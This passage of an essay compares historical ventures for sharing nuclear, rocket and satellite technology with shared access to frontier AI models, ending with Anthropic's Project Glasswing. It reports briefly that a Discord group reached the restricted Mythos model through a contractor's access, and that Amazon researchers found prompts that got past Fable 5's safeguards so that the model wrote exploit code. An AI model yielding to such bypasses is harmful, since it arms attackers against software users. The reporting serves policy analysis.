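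Urenco has also supplied centrifuges for plants in the United States and France under a black-box arrangement, in which the buyer operates the machines but does not learn their classified design. The Urenco governments generally do not sell enrichment technology, and they made these exceptions through agreements with the American and French governments. The American agreement covers the secret information that goes to the United States and any information that comes back. Hosted access to an AI model similarly lets people use it without receiving the means to copy it.

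A black box does more to protect the design of the machines than to control how they are used. A government that seized an enrichment plant could try to keep the machines running for a forbidden purpose, although it might have trouble repairing or replacing them. It might also take one apart to study the design. The 2005 report distinguishes four levels of access for partners: full access to the technology, knowledge of how to assemble and maintain it, knowledge of how to operate it, or none. Even operators who never see the design learn something from running the plant.

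Nothing in these sources indicates that the American or French plants have leaked Urenco's designs, but this is weak evidence that black boxes would stop a determined proliferator. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and their own experience of enrichment, so neither needed to copy a centrifuge to get a bomb.

### Eurodif

Eurodif gave its partners enriched uranium without teaching them how to make it. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in a single plant in France, and each was entitled to a share of the product proportional to its investment. Only France held the sensitive technology, and it controlled the plant's management and operation. The 2005 report therefore rates Eurodif above Urenco as a model for preventing proliferation.

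Iran's investment gave it a financial stake and a claim on fuel, but no plant or design it could take back to Iran. Like Italy, Iran could not use its share of the fuel after its plans for nuclear power changed. It eventually got back most of its initial investment, and France's share of the company grew.

Iran later built its own enrichment plants with technology that came from Urenco, not Eurodif, so Eurodif's restrictions on technology seem to have worked. But owning a stake in Eurodif did not permanently end Iran's interest in enriching uranium for itself. The case is a poor test of whether a reliable fuel supply would have done so, because Iran had recovered most of its money and the 1979 revolution had replaced its government.

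Eurodif's secrecy made it safer but less attractive to partners. When the company decided to replace its old technology with centrifuges, shareholders other than France took part in the broad decision but could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks. They had to trust France's confidential judgement. The experts thought that some partners might find this unacceptable, and that the model would appeal mainly to states that want fuel and have little interest in management or advanced technology. These are probably not the states most likely to build a dangerous plant of their own.

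### Fewer plants or wider knowledge

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, commissioned the 2005 report in 2004, when governments worried that more countries would acquire enrichment and reprocessing plants. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Glaser (2009) describes the debate about limiting national ownership as largely a response to this concern.

The experts saw several advantages in shared plants. If a few large plants replace many small ones, inspectors can watch each more carefully on the same budget, and thieves have fewer places to steal material from. Staff from different countries can watch one another. They also make it harder for the host country to seize the plant, because it would first have to expel them, and their governments would know.

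But the experts warned that cooperation could spread the knowledge needed to make material for weapons. A partner could also use the venture as cover for a secret programme, since it would have an innocent reason to train engineers and buy equipment. A 1970s IAEA study of regional fuel centres had emphasised the benefits of having fewer plants but not mentioned the spread of expertise.

The experts did not quantify either side of the trade-off, but an invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that six of ten countries would build national plants, and that each of the six has a 5% chance of using its plant to make a bomb. The expected number of new nuclear powers is 0.3. A joint plant would replace the national ones but train engineers from all ten countries. If each country then has a 3% chance of building a bomb with a secret plant, the expected number is still 0.3. If the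 partners learn nothing from the joint plant, and each of the six that wanted its own plant has a 1% chance of building a bomb in secret while the other four have none, the expected number falls to 0.06.

The experts reached a similar conclusion. They thought Urenco's model suited partners that had already developed the technology, because sharing it would teach them relatively little, and that Eurodif's model was better when most partners had not developed it. They also considered supply guarantees without shared ownership, and listed as an advantage that these would spread no further know-how.

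Neither kind of venture works well if it loses money. The 1970s study estimated that a regional reprocessing centre would need 40–60% less investment than national plants in countries with fairly large nuclear programmes. It also found that the centre would be uneconomic if uranium fell from the assumed $40 a pound to $30. The price fell below $30 three years after the study finished, and nobody built a regional centre.

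The experts concluded that the initiatives of the 1970s and 1980s failed mainly because states could not agree on which commitments a country should have to make to take part. Requiring every country to use shared plants would change the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members may develop their own peaceful fuel cycle. The experts therefore considered voluntary arrangements more promising for the time being.

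### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

One of the voluntary arrangements proposed was a fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose normal supply of nuclear fuel is cut off. It addresses one reason a government might give for building an enrichment plant, which is that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers.

The IAEA's board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it the following July. The bank began operating in December 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. According to the IAEA, it holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. This material is suitable for ordinary power reactors and would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. The Times of Central Asia reported that donors including the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and the Nuclear Threat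 Initiative, an American non-profit, gave $150 million to cover the estimated costs of 20 years of operation.

Only IAEA members can draw on the bank, and the IAEA sets strict conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant, and the country must be unable to get it from the market, another state or any other source.
- The country must have an agreement that places all its nuclear material under safeguards. The agency's latest safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the board must not be considering any safeguards problem there.
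- The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank.

The country may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich, reprocess or transfer the uranium without the agency's consent. Safeguards apply wherever the uranium goes.

The experts had worried that a country in need of fuel would have to win over all 35 governments on the IAEA's board instead of dealing with one or a few suppliers. The bank partly avoids this because the board approved the criteria in advance, and the agency's Director General decides whether a request meets them. But a country cannot qualify while the board is considering a safeguards problem there, so a political dispute could still cut it off when it most needs fuel.

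The bank also requires less than the experts had suggested. They thought a country would probably have to give up enrichment and reprocessing and accept the additional protocol. The bank's criteria include neither condition, and the IAEA says the bank does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel-cycle plants. This probably made the bank easier for governments to accept, but it also lets a country use the bank as insurance and still build an enrichment plant. The bank can reduce demand for such plants only by reassuring governments that they don't need one.

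The host plant said that nobody had requested uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank is meant only as a last resort, so the lack of requests does not mean it has failed. The enrichment market was already working well in 2005, and Russia, Britain and the United States have set up reserves or guarantees of their own. But without any requests, nobody knows whether the bank would deliver promptly in a political crisis, and a government that doubts it would has a reason to keep the option of enriching its own uranium.

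The bank's conditions also bar any country that the board suspects of breaking its safeguards agreement, even though that may be the country whose enrichment plant other governments most want to prevent. Separate negotiations have to deal with such countries. For example, Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Kazakhstan signalled it would take Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal. The bank, by contrast, offers safer material to countries that already comply.

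### The ventures compared

The table shows how much technology each arrangement shared and whether anyone is known to have misused it. It includes both theft by outsiders and diversion by partners, because either can spread the technology.

| Venture | What was pooled | What partners learned | Known diversion or theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority (proposed in 1946) | Raw materials, dangerous plants and research | Nothing, because nobody built it; its international staff could have learned a great deal | None |
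| Eurochemic | Money, research, training and a reprocessing plant | How to reprocess fuel, with no ban on using the knowledge in national plants | None reported |
| Urenco | Centrifuge technology, plants, management and sales | How to design, build and run enrichment plants, although the company divided the work among the partners after 1993 | Khan's theft through a Dutch contractor in the 1970s; Pakistan, Iran and North Korea later used Urenco-based technology |
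| Urenco's black-box supply to the United States and France | Working centrifuges | How to operate them, but not their classified design | None reported |
| Eurodif | Money and enriched uranium | Very little about enrichment, because France kept the technology | None reported |
| IAEA fuel bank | A reserve of low-enriched uranium | Nothing about enrichment | None reported; the host plant said nobody had requested any uranium |

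## Case histories from open science, rockets, satellites and weapons scientists

The partners in Urenco and Eurodif knew from the start that their plants could serve a weapons programme. People who share physics, weather rockets or telephone links have less reason to think about weapons and usually set fewer conditions. Other programmes have worked with scientists who already knew how to build weapons. The evidence on both kinds of programme is thinner than that on nuclear plants, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the conclusions.

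### CERN and Iraq

Ho and colleagues cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent for joint AI safety research. CERN pools money, accelerators and staff from many countries. Its founding convention rules out military work, and it publishes its results.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, who later led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, worked at CERN in the 1970s. A profile in Science, based on an interview with him, says that he joined Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission in 1966, returned to Europe in 1970 and spent five years at CERN. Times Higher Education also reports that he worked there, but says he was back in Iraq by 1974. Nobody seriously disputes that he worked at CERN, but there is disagreement about whether Iraq's weapons programme gained anything from it.

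*The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) argues that open science at CERN helped spread dual-use capability to Iraq. Andre Gsponer was a physicist on a CERN experiment in 1979 when an Iraqi engineer asked a team member how they had built its unusual, very large magnet. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium with magnets, as the United States had done during the Second World War. In 1980 he left CERN to work on disarmament and wrote a paper warning about the method and mentioning Iraq for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The warning had little effect. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had chosen this method.

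The discovery supports Gsponer's guess about the method, but not necessarily the idea that CERN helped. The physicist in charge of the magnet confirmed to a Swiss newspaper in 1995 that the engineer had visited, but said the engineer had received only information that was already published. Iraq also ended up using a different design. CERN's director-general made both points in a letter to the newspaper. Jack Steinberger, a Nobel laureate at CERN, wrote that Gsponer had invented the connection and that the magnet was of no conceivable interest for enrichment. Neither man was neutral, since Steinberger was defending a laboratory where he had worked for decades and Gsponer had left physics partly because of this incident.

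Khidhir Hamza, a senior scientist in the Iraqi programme, provides some independent support. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies* (Albright and O'Neill, 1999) reports his claim that Jafar brought home "the entire CERN library", apparently meaning its software for designing magnets, and that colleagues later went back for more. But Albright and O'Neill found Hamza's written account deficient and the interviews inconsistent, and he did not respond when they raised these problems. Hamza also said that the programs were originally American and that Iraq obtained others from a subscription library and from companies, so by his account CERN was not the only source.

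Iraq had other sources that were probably more useful. Davis and Kay, two of the UN inspectors, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the Iraqis started from unclassified data from the American wartime project. *Atoms for Peace by US gave nuclear key to Iraq* (Hanley, 2003) describes how the Iraqi scientist Imad Khadduri found a box of these wartime reports in a locked attic. The United States had given them to Iraq in 1956. Khadduri also collected patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in Geneva. If his account is accurate, this agency contributed more to the Iraqi programme than CERN did, by making inventions public.

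The dates are also uncertain. Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they decided on a secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, and began exploring the magnetic method in 1982. Jafar's memoir also dates the quest for weapons to the bombing, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (2005). If those dates are right, the engineer visited CERN before there was a real programme to help. However, the officials had a motive to blame Israel, and Hamza described a search for magnet software in the 1970s. The two accounts may be compatible, because an engineer might well have been asking questions abroad before anyone in Baghdad had settled on a plan. USC Dornsife cites a 2011 study, based partly on interviews with Iraqi scientists, that called the effort before the bombing "both directionless and disorganized".

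Jafar probably gained tacit knowledge at CERN from years of work on large experiments, and he met people there who later answered a visitor's questions. But he had also worked at British laboratories, and national laboratories could be just as open. Hamza visited Argonne, an American one, in the mid-1970s and recalled that "once you are in, you could talk to anybody". A laboratory can restrict access later, as CERN did in 1999, when two Serb scientists had to leave during the war over Kosovo. By then, Jafar had been back in Iraq for more than 20 years.

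Openness also exposed Iraq, because the engineer's question alerted Gsponer. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, whom Erkman and colleagues quote, thought that foreign collaborators could monitor a country's scientists. In the early 1980s Wilson passed on Jafar's request to borrow research materials from the United States, and suggested sending with them a collaborator who reported to an intelligence agency. The US government refused. Gsponer suspects that Jafar wanted a link with the American laboratory that had once enriched uranium with magnets. That may be true, but it would not make Wilson's idea a bad one.

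In Pakistan, as in Iraq, the same physicists might do open research and weapons work. CERN Courier's *Ishfaq Ahmad 1930–2018* (2018) describes Ahmad, the architect of Pakistan's collaboration with CERN, as crucial to the country's civil and military nuclear technology. This is not evidence that knowledge from CERN contributed to Pakistan's weapons, but a laboratory's ban on military work cannot control what its visitors do elsewhere.

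### The Thumba rocket range

The link between civilian cooperation and a weapon is much clearer in India. On 21 November 1963 an American rocket launched from Thumba, on India's southern coast, released a cloud of sodium vapour that showed the winds at high altitude. Logan describes this as the first research rocket launch in India and a joint effort with the United States and France. The UN had been encouraging countries to cooperate in the peaceful use of space, and India formally dedicated the Thumba range to the UN on 2 February 1968, according to Wikipedia's *Thumba Equatorial Rocket Launching Station*. By then India had flown a small rocket of its own design.

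The Wisconsin Project's *Indian Missiles* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Russia helped to build and equip India's rocket range, and launched more than 350 small rockets from it over 12 years. The foreign partners also provided training, and Indian engineers learned to work with solid rocket fuel, a technology later used in the first stage of the Agni missile.

A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, an engineer who trained in the United States, visited the centres where Americans had designed and were flying Scout, a small satellite launcher. He later led the development of India's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, which the Wisconsin Project calls a "carbon copy" of Scout. That is probably an exaggeration, because the rockets used different control systems, but their general design was similar. According to War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, NASA showed Indian scientists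 Scout's specifications, and the United States then limited its support.

India tested its Agni missile in May 1989. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *India's Missiles* (1989) reports that the missile's first-stage motor, heat shield and guidance system all came from the space programme. A paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States concludes that India used its space programme to build the skills and infrastructure for missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Space Aid to India* notes that earlier space powers had done the reverse, adapting missiles to launch satellites. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi said in 1989 that Agni was a research vehicle, not a weapons system, but India later developed versions with several ranges.

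It is harder to say how much of this India owed to the UN's sponsorship. The range had been open for more than four years before its dedication, and individual governments provided the rockets, the training and the visits to American centres. These governments were competing for influence in India, so they would probably have offered similar help without the UN. Some of the most direct assistance was unrelated to Thumba. The Wisconsin Project's *India*, a list of the country's foreign suppliers, reports that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles became the models for Agni's second stage and for another Indian missile. India had received the Soviet missiles as weapons, so no peaceful venture was needed to disguise the transfer.

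*Another global history of science*, which traces the Indian and Chinese rocket programmes through international networks of scientists, finds that domestic aims drove both. Even with foreign help, India took about 26 years to get from the first launch at Thumba to the Agni test, and its space programme fell more than a decade behind its founder's schedule. The help may have saved India several years, but nobody has a good estimate.

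The Wisconsin Project campaigns against exports that help countries build weapons and republishes the Bulletin article, so these sources are less independent than they look. They are more reliable on which parts went into the missile than on whether India could have made those parts alone. Still, the evidence that civilian work ended up in a weapon is much stronger here than for CERN.

### INTELSAT

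INTELSAT shared the use of satellites without sharing the rockets that launched them. It began in 1964, when the United States and a group of mostly allied countries agreed to build a worldwide network for telephone calls, television and data. The members owned the satellites together and divided the profits. Comsat, the American company that ran the network, initially held about 60% of the votes, and the next largest member had 17%. A renegotiation in the early 1970s reduced Comsat's share to 40%.

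The United States generously shared the technology for ground stations, which send and receive the satellites' signals. American and British engineers ran seminars on how to build and operate them, detailed enough to specify which reference books a station should keep. Station operators complained that they had no chance to ask about their own problems. As the equipment became more complicated, discussion had to replace the lectures, which suggests that tacit knowledge was becoming more important. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania all had INTELSAT stations.

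Launch technology was treated differently because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile. From 1965 to 1983, every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Florida, and the United States restricted exports of important launch equipment. INTELSAT's agreements did not contain this restriction, and INTELSAT had few means of enforcing one, so the limit depended on American export law and the large American lead.

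The limit held fairly well within the network, and there is no sign that members learned to build launchers through INTELSAT. But the technology still spread outside it. France disliked depending on American rockets and developed its own launchers, which flew from French Guiana. The restriction increased French demand for an independent capability, although France already had nuclear weapons and would probably have wanted its own rockets anyway. India reached orbit in 1980 with the SLV-3.

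INTELSAT may have reduced governments' demand for their own military satellite networks. In the 1960s few countries could afford separate civilian and military satellites, and one way to pay for a military network was to sell spare capacity to civilian customers. INTELSAT offered those customers a cheap service and used its near-monopoly to keep competitors out. This made a national network harder to finance, but it is not clear how many governments gave up plans for one as a result.

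The ground stations also had military uses. In 1972 US Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to selling one to China because it would improve the Chinese military's communications. INTELSAT's 1971 agreement prohibited military use of its satellites, but governments could build separate military systems, and some did. Much of the knowledge about ground stations would presumably have spread through commercial sales anyway, though more slowly and at a higher price to poorer countries.

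Most of the accessible history of INTELSAT comes from American and other English-language sources, which document launch sites much better than what foreign engineers learned. The case still shows that a body can share a service widely while one member keeps the most dangerous component. Satellite technology suited this arrangement because nobody can turn a ground station into a rocket.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

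After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow tried to stop weapons knowledge from spreading by paying scientists to do civilian research. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and foreign governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes the centre as a consortium of twelve countries and the European Union, established in 1992. The members pooled money and scientific contacts. They had little need to provide dangerous technology, because the scientists already knew more about it than most of the members.

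*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the main evidence on whether such payments work. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes across Russia, and asked whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball.

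Overall, 21% said they would consider such a move, including 12% of those with a Western grant and 25% of those without one. Two groups of equal size should average 18.5%, not 21%. Missing answers or statistical corrections may explain the discrepancy, which does not affect the direction of the result. With about 300 scientists in each group, the sampling error on the 13-point gap would be roughly six points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The uncertainty is somewhat larger if scientists at the same institute tend to give similar answers.

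The grants may not have caused the whole difference. Scientists with foreign friends, good English and strong publications are more likely to win a Western grant, and they also have better alternatives to a job in North Korea. Ball and Gerber report in the abstract of a conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to go. Winners of Russian grants were presumably capable too, so general ability probably does not explain the gap. But scientists who already felt closer to the West may have been more likely to apply for Western grants.

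The sample also left out the people governments worried about most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy would not let the researchers into its institutes, which included the nuclear weapons laboratories. Among those who did take part, scientists with a background in weapons research were neither more nor less willing to go than the others. This makes the omission slightly less worrying, but a nuclear weapons designer could expect far better offers than an ordinary chemist. The US State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey to evaluate its own work. The figures cover Western grants in general, so they cannot show whether a multilateral centre does better than separate national programmes.

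Scientists who said they would consider a job might also never have taken one. They would have needed an offer, a way to leave the country and a willingness to move their families to Pyongyang or Tehran. But people who seriously intended to go had good reason to hide it from an interviewer. Records of what scientists actually did are patchy. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated, and says that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of its institutes, wrote that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. He reportedly got no response.

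Scientists could also pass on what they knew without leaving Russia. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that the problem increasingly involved training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The US National Academies noted that knowledge could leak when scientists travelled or used the internet, and that the ISTC could not by itself prevent determined espionage. Research grants were less likely to reach technicians, retired staff and administrators, who also had useful information.

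How much the grants achieved depends on how many people it takes to do harm. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 scientists are willing to leave, and that each of those 250 has a 1% chance of doing so. If grants reduce the number willing to 120, the expected number who leave falls from 2.5 to 1.2, but the chance that at least one leaves falls only from 92% to 70%. Grants on this scale are therefore a substantial obstacle to a weapons programme that needs a large team, but much less protection against one that lacks only one expert.

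The payments could also have had a drawback, since they helped institutes keep weapons experts together and so preserved some of Russia's latent capability. This mattered less for proliferation because Russia already had the weapons. The centre also depended on Russia's consent as host, and almost 20 years after the centre was founded, Russia was signalling that it intended to leave.

### Safety advice between rivals

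Nuclear rivals have also helped each other prevent accidents and theft, since both would suffer if someone set off a weapon without permission. The United States could share some safety technologies with its rivals but had trouble sharing others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that this depended on how complex the technology was.

In the early 1960s the United States was fitting some of its nuclear weapons with locks that prevented their use without a code. It could share the general idea with the Soviet Union, and Soviet engineers could then develop locks for their own weapons without either side revealing how its weapons worked.

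Later safety systems were more complex and more closely tied to the weapons they protected. A written description was no longer enough, because the recipient also needed tacit knowledge. Specialists had to work together for long periods, and a question about a safety device could easily lead to one about the weapon. Ding therefore thinks complex transfers depend on scientists who know and trust each other well enough to help without revealing secrets. Such relationships take years to develop.

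American and Chinese nuclear laboratories cooperated cautiously from 1994 to 1999. Committees from both governments approved the topics in advance. The Americans checked visitors' backgrounds, decided which areas they could enter and briefed their own staff on how to handle sensitive questions. Much of the work concerned storage rather than weapons. The two sides built a demonstration site in Beijing, and the Americans supplied equipment for it, including cameras, locks and a barcode system for tracking material. China could have bought most of this elsewhere, so the advice on how to use it was probably worth more than the equipment.

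The programme had funding equivalent to about two full-time staff, and its effects were limited. The two sides were planning to apply the methods at a working Chinese fuel plant when the programme ended, and the cost discouraged China from adopting them widely. In 1999 a US congressional report alleged that China had used the exchanges to steal nuclear secrets. Critics have since discredited many of the report's main claims, but the accusation was enough to end the programme. There is no good public evidence that the exchanges leaked weapon designs, though a successful theft might never have become public.

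Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, considered exchanges with China riskier than those with Russia because China's weapons programme was less advanced, so China had more to learn. American laboratories worked with Russian ones for longer than with Chinese ones, helped by personal trust between the scientists. Cooperation on protecting nuclear material nevertheless began to falter in the late 1990s, when officials on both sides took more control from the scientists. Closer supervision may reduce leakage, but it can also prevent the contact that makes complex help useful.

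### Beginners and experts

Hecker's point about China applies to the other cases. At Thumba, foreign engineers taught people who were new to rocketry, and some of what they taught was later used in a missile. The ISTC paid weapons scientists who had already mastered their subject, so contact with foreigners could influence where they worked without adding much to what they knew about weapons. The IAEA's experts similarly thought that fully sharing enrichment technology was safest among partners that already had it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to bring AI to countries that lack it, because training would help those countries most but could also teach them the most about dangerous uses.

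Foreign contacts seem to have affected scientists in opposite ways. Jafar went home after his years in Europe and built up a weapons programme. But Hamza also said that an Iraqi institute sent ten students to the United States to study lasers and none came back. This supports Hymans's argument that training abroad can weaken a weapons programme, as do Ball and Gerber's results, at least for scientists who valued their Western connections. Still, gaining one scientist like Jafar may matter more to a programme than losing ten students.

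In all five cases, the countries had other ways to get what they wanted. Iraq had American reports and public patents, India had several governments competing to help it, and France could afford to develop its own rockets. Withholding a technology from a shared project therefore did not guarantee that it would stay rare. INTELSAT's members apparently did not learn to build launchers from the network, while India's work at Thumba contributed directly to its missile programme. Even so, both France and India could launch satellites by the end of the 1980s.

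## What has happened so far when access to frontier AI was shared

No international body yet holds frontier models or distributes them to its members. The closest evidence comes from a company that let selected organisations use a dangerous model, and from a network of government institutes that test models together. Most of this evidence is less than a year old, so a leak could have come to light by now, but it is too early to tell whether access changed any government's plans to build its own systems.

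### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave hosted access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the same access. Anthropic kept the weights and offered up to $100 million of free use.

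The arrangement resembles the version of Ho and colleagues' Collaborative that distributes access to existing models. The main difference is that a company chose the members. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be better suited to running the work.

In late April, a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed a plan to expand the membership from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official cited the risk of misuse and a concern that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the service to federal agencies. Those agencies included the National Security Agency, which both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. A rule that members may use a model only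 for defence would be hard to enforce against an agency that does both.

Anthropic expanded the programme anyway. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, as it announced in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, names 15 of the countries:

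- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom
- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
- India, Japan and South Korea

The newspaper's list also included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Most of the countries listed are American allies, and none is in Africa or Latin America. A representative of a Chinese think tank had asked for access that spring and was immediately refused, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, which cites the New York Times.

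In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader has most reason to share with its closest rival. Anthropic did the opposite, which makes sense if it aimed to protect software rather than to slow a race, so Glasswing doesn't test whether access persuades a rival to hold back. Poorer countries, which Ho and colleagues thought might need a Collaborative, got little direct access either. They may still have benefited, because they use much of the software that the partners repaired, and a repair can reach everyone who runs a program without teaching them how to find the flaw.

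### The defensive gain

The figures in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) suggest that the gain was large. After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model in an earlier version.

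Anthropic had an interest in good results, but outsiders checked some of them. The company had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security experts, nearly all from independent firms, examined 1,752 of the possible flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed about 91% of the 1,752 as real and 62% as high or critical.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%, by late May. Many of the reports were recent, so the share probably rose later, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported. Until a flaw is fixed, a description of it is useful to an attacker even without access to the model. An international body that pooled such findings would have to guard them as carefully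 as the model itself.

### Unauthorised users

A small group in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member was an Anthropic contractor, and the group used this person's access. They guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps to train AI systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyber attacks, but it still had access two weeks after the launch.

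The Discord group's access to Mythos, like Khan's theft from Urenco, began with a contractor rather than a partner. But Khan left with designs that nobody could take back, while the group could use Mythos only through Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could cut off its access once it noticed the intrusion. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier, which suggests that its own monitoring may not have found the group first.

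David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also thought that if a chat group could get in, China already had. The first claim is a reasonable guess about any programme of this size, but there is much less evidence for the second. In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the US government suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it was unclear which group it was or how it had gained access. Anthropic said that officials had not raised the matter with it.

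### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past some of those safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

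Anthropic and the White House disagreed about the danger. On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness. The next day David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the company had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if the tests were sound, the order withheld a capability that people could already get elsewhere.

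On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore the restricted model, Mythos 5, to more than 100 companies and institutions in the United States, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that stopped Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the US organizations did.

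ENISA's experience shows how little a foreign partner could rely on the company's promise. Anthropic had offered it access in late May, but after the order the European Union also had to negotiate with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months late and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. An unnamed source told reporters that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either. The institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

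The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order was probably not aimed at Europe, and that it singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This may well be right, but the motive made no difference to a European hospital that lost access to the model.

### Access that someone else can end

Hosted access could reduce demand for national programmes by giving governments a tolerable substitute, but the order made that substitute look less reliable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now as essential as electricity and that others could unplug whatever infrastructure they controlled. Politicians elsewhere in Europe also called for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under a country's own control. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries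 asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Miller's work on nuclear power suggests that a supplier can discourage weapons programmes in countries that depend on it for fuel. But this works only if countries that keep their promises can expect to keep their supply. European users lost Fable 5 although no one has reported that they broke any condition, so the episode gave them no reason to think good behaviour would protect their access. In a similar case, France responded to American control of satellite launches by building its own rockets.

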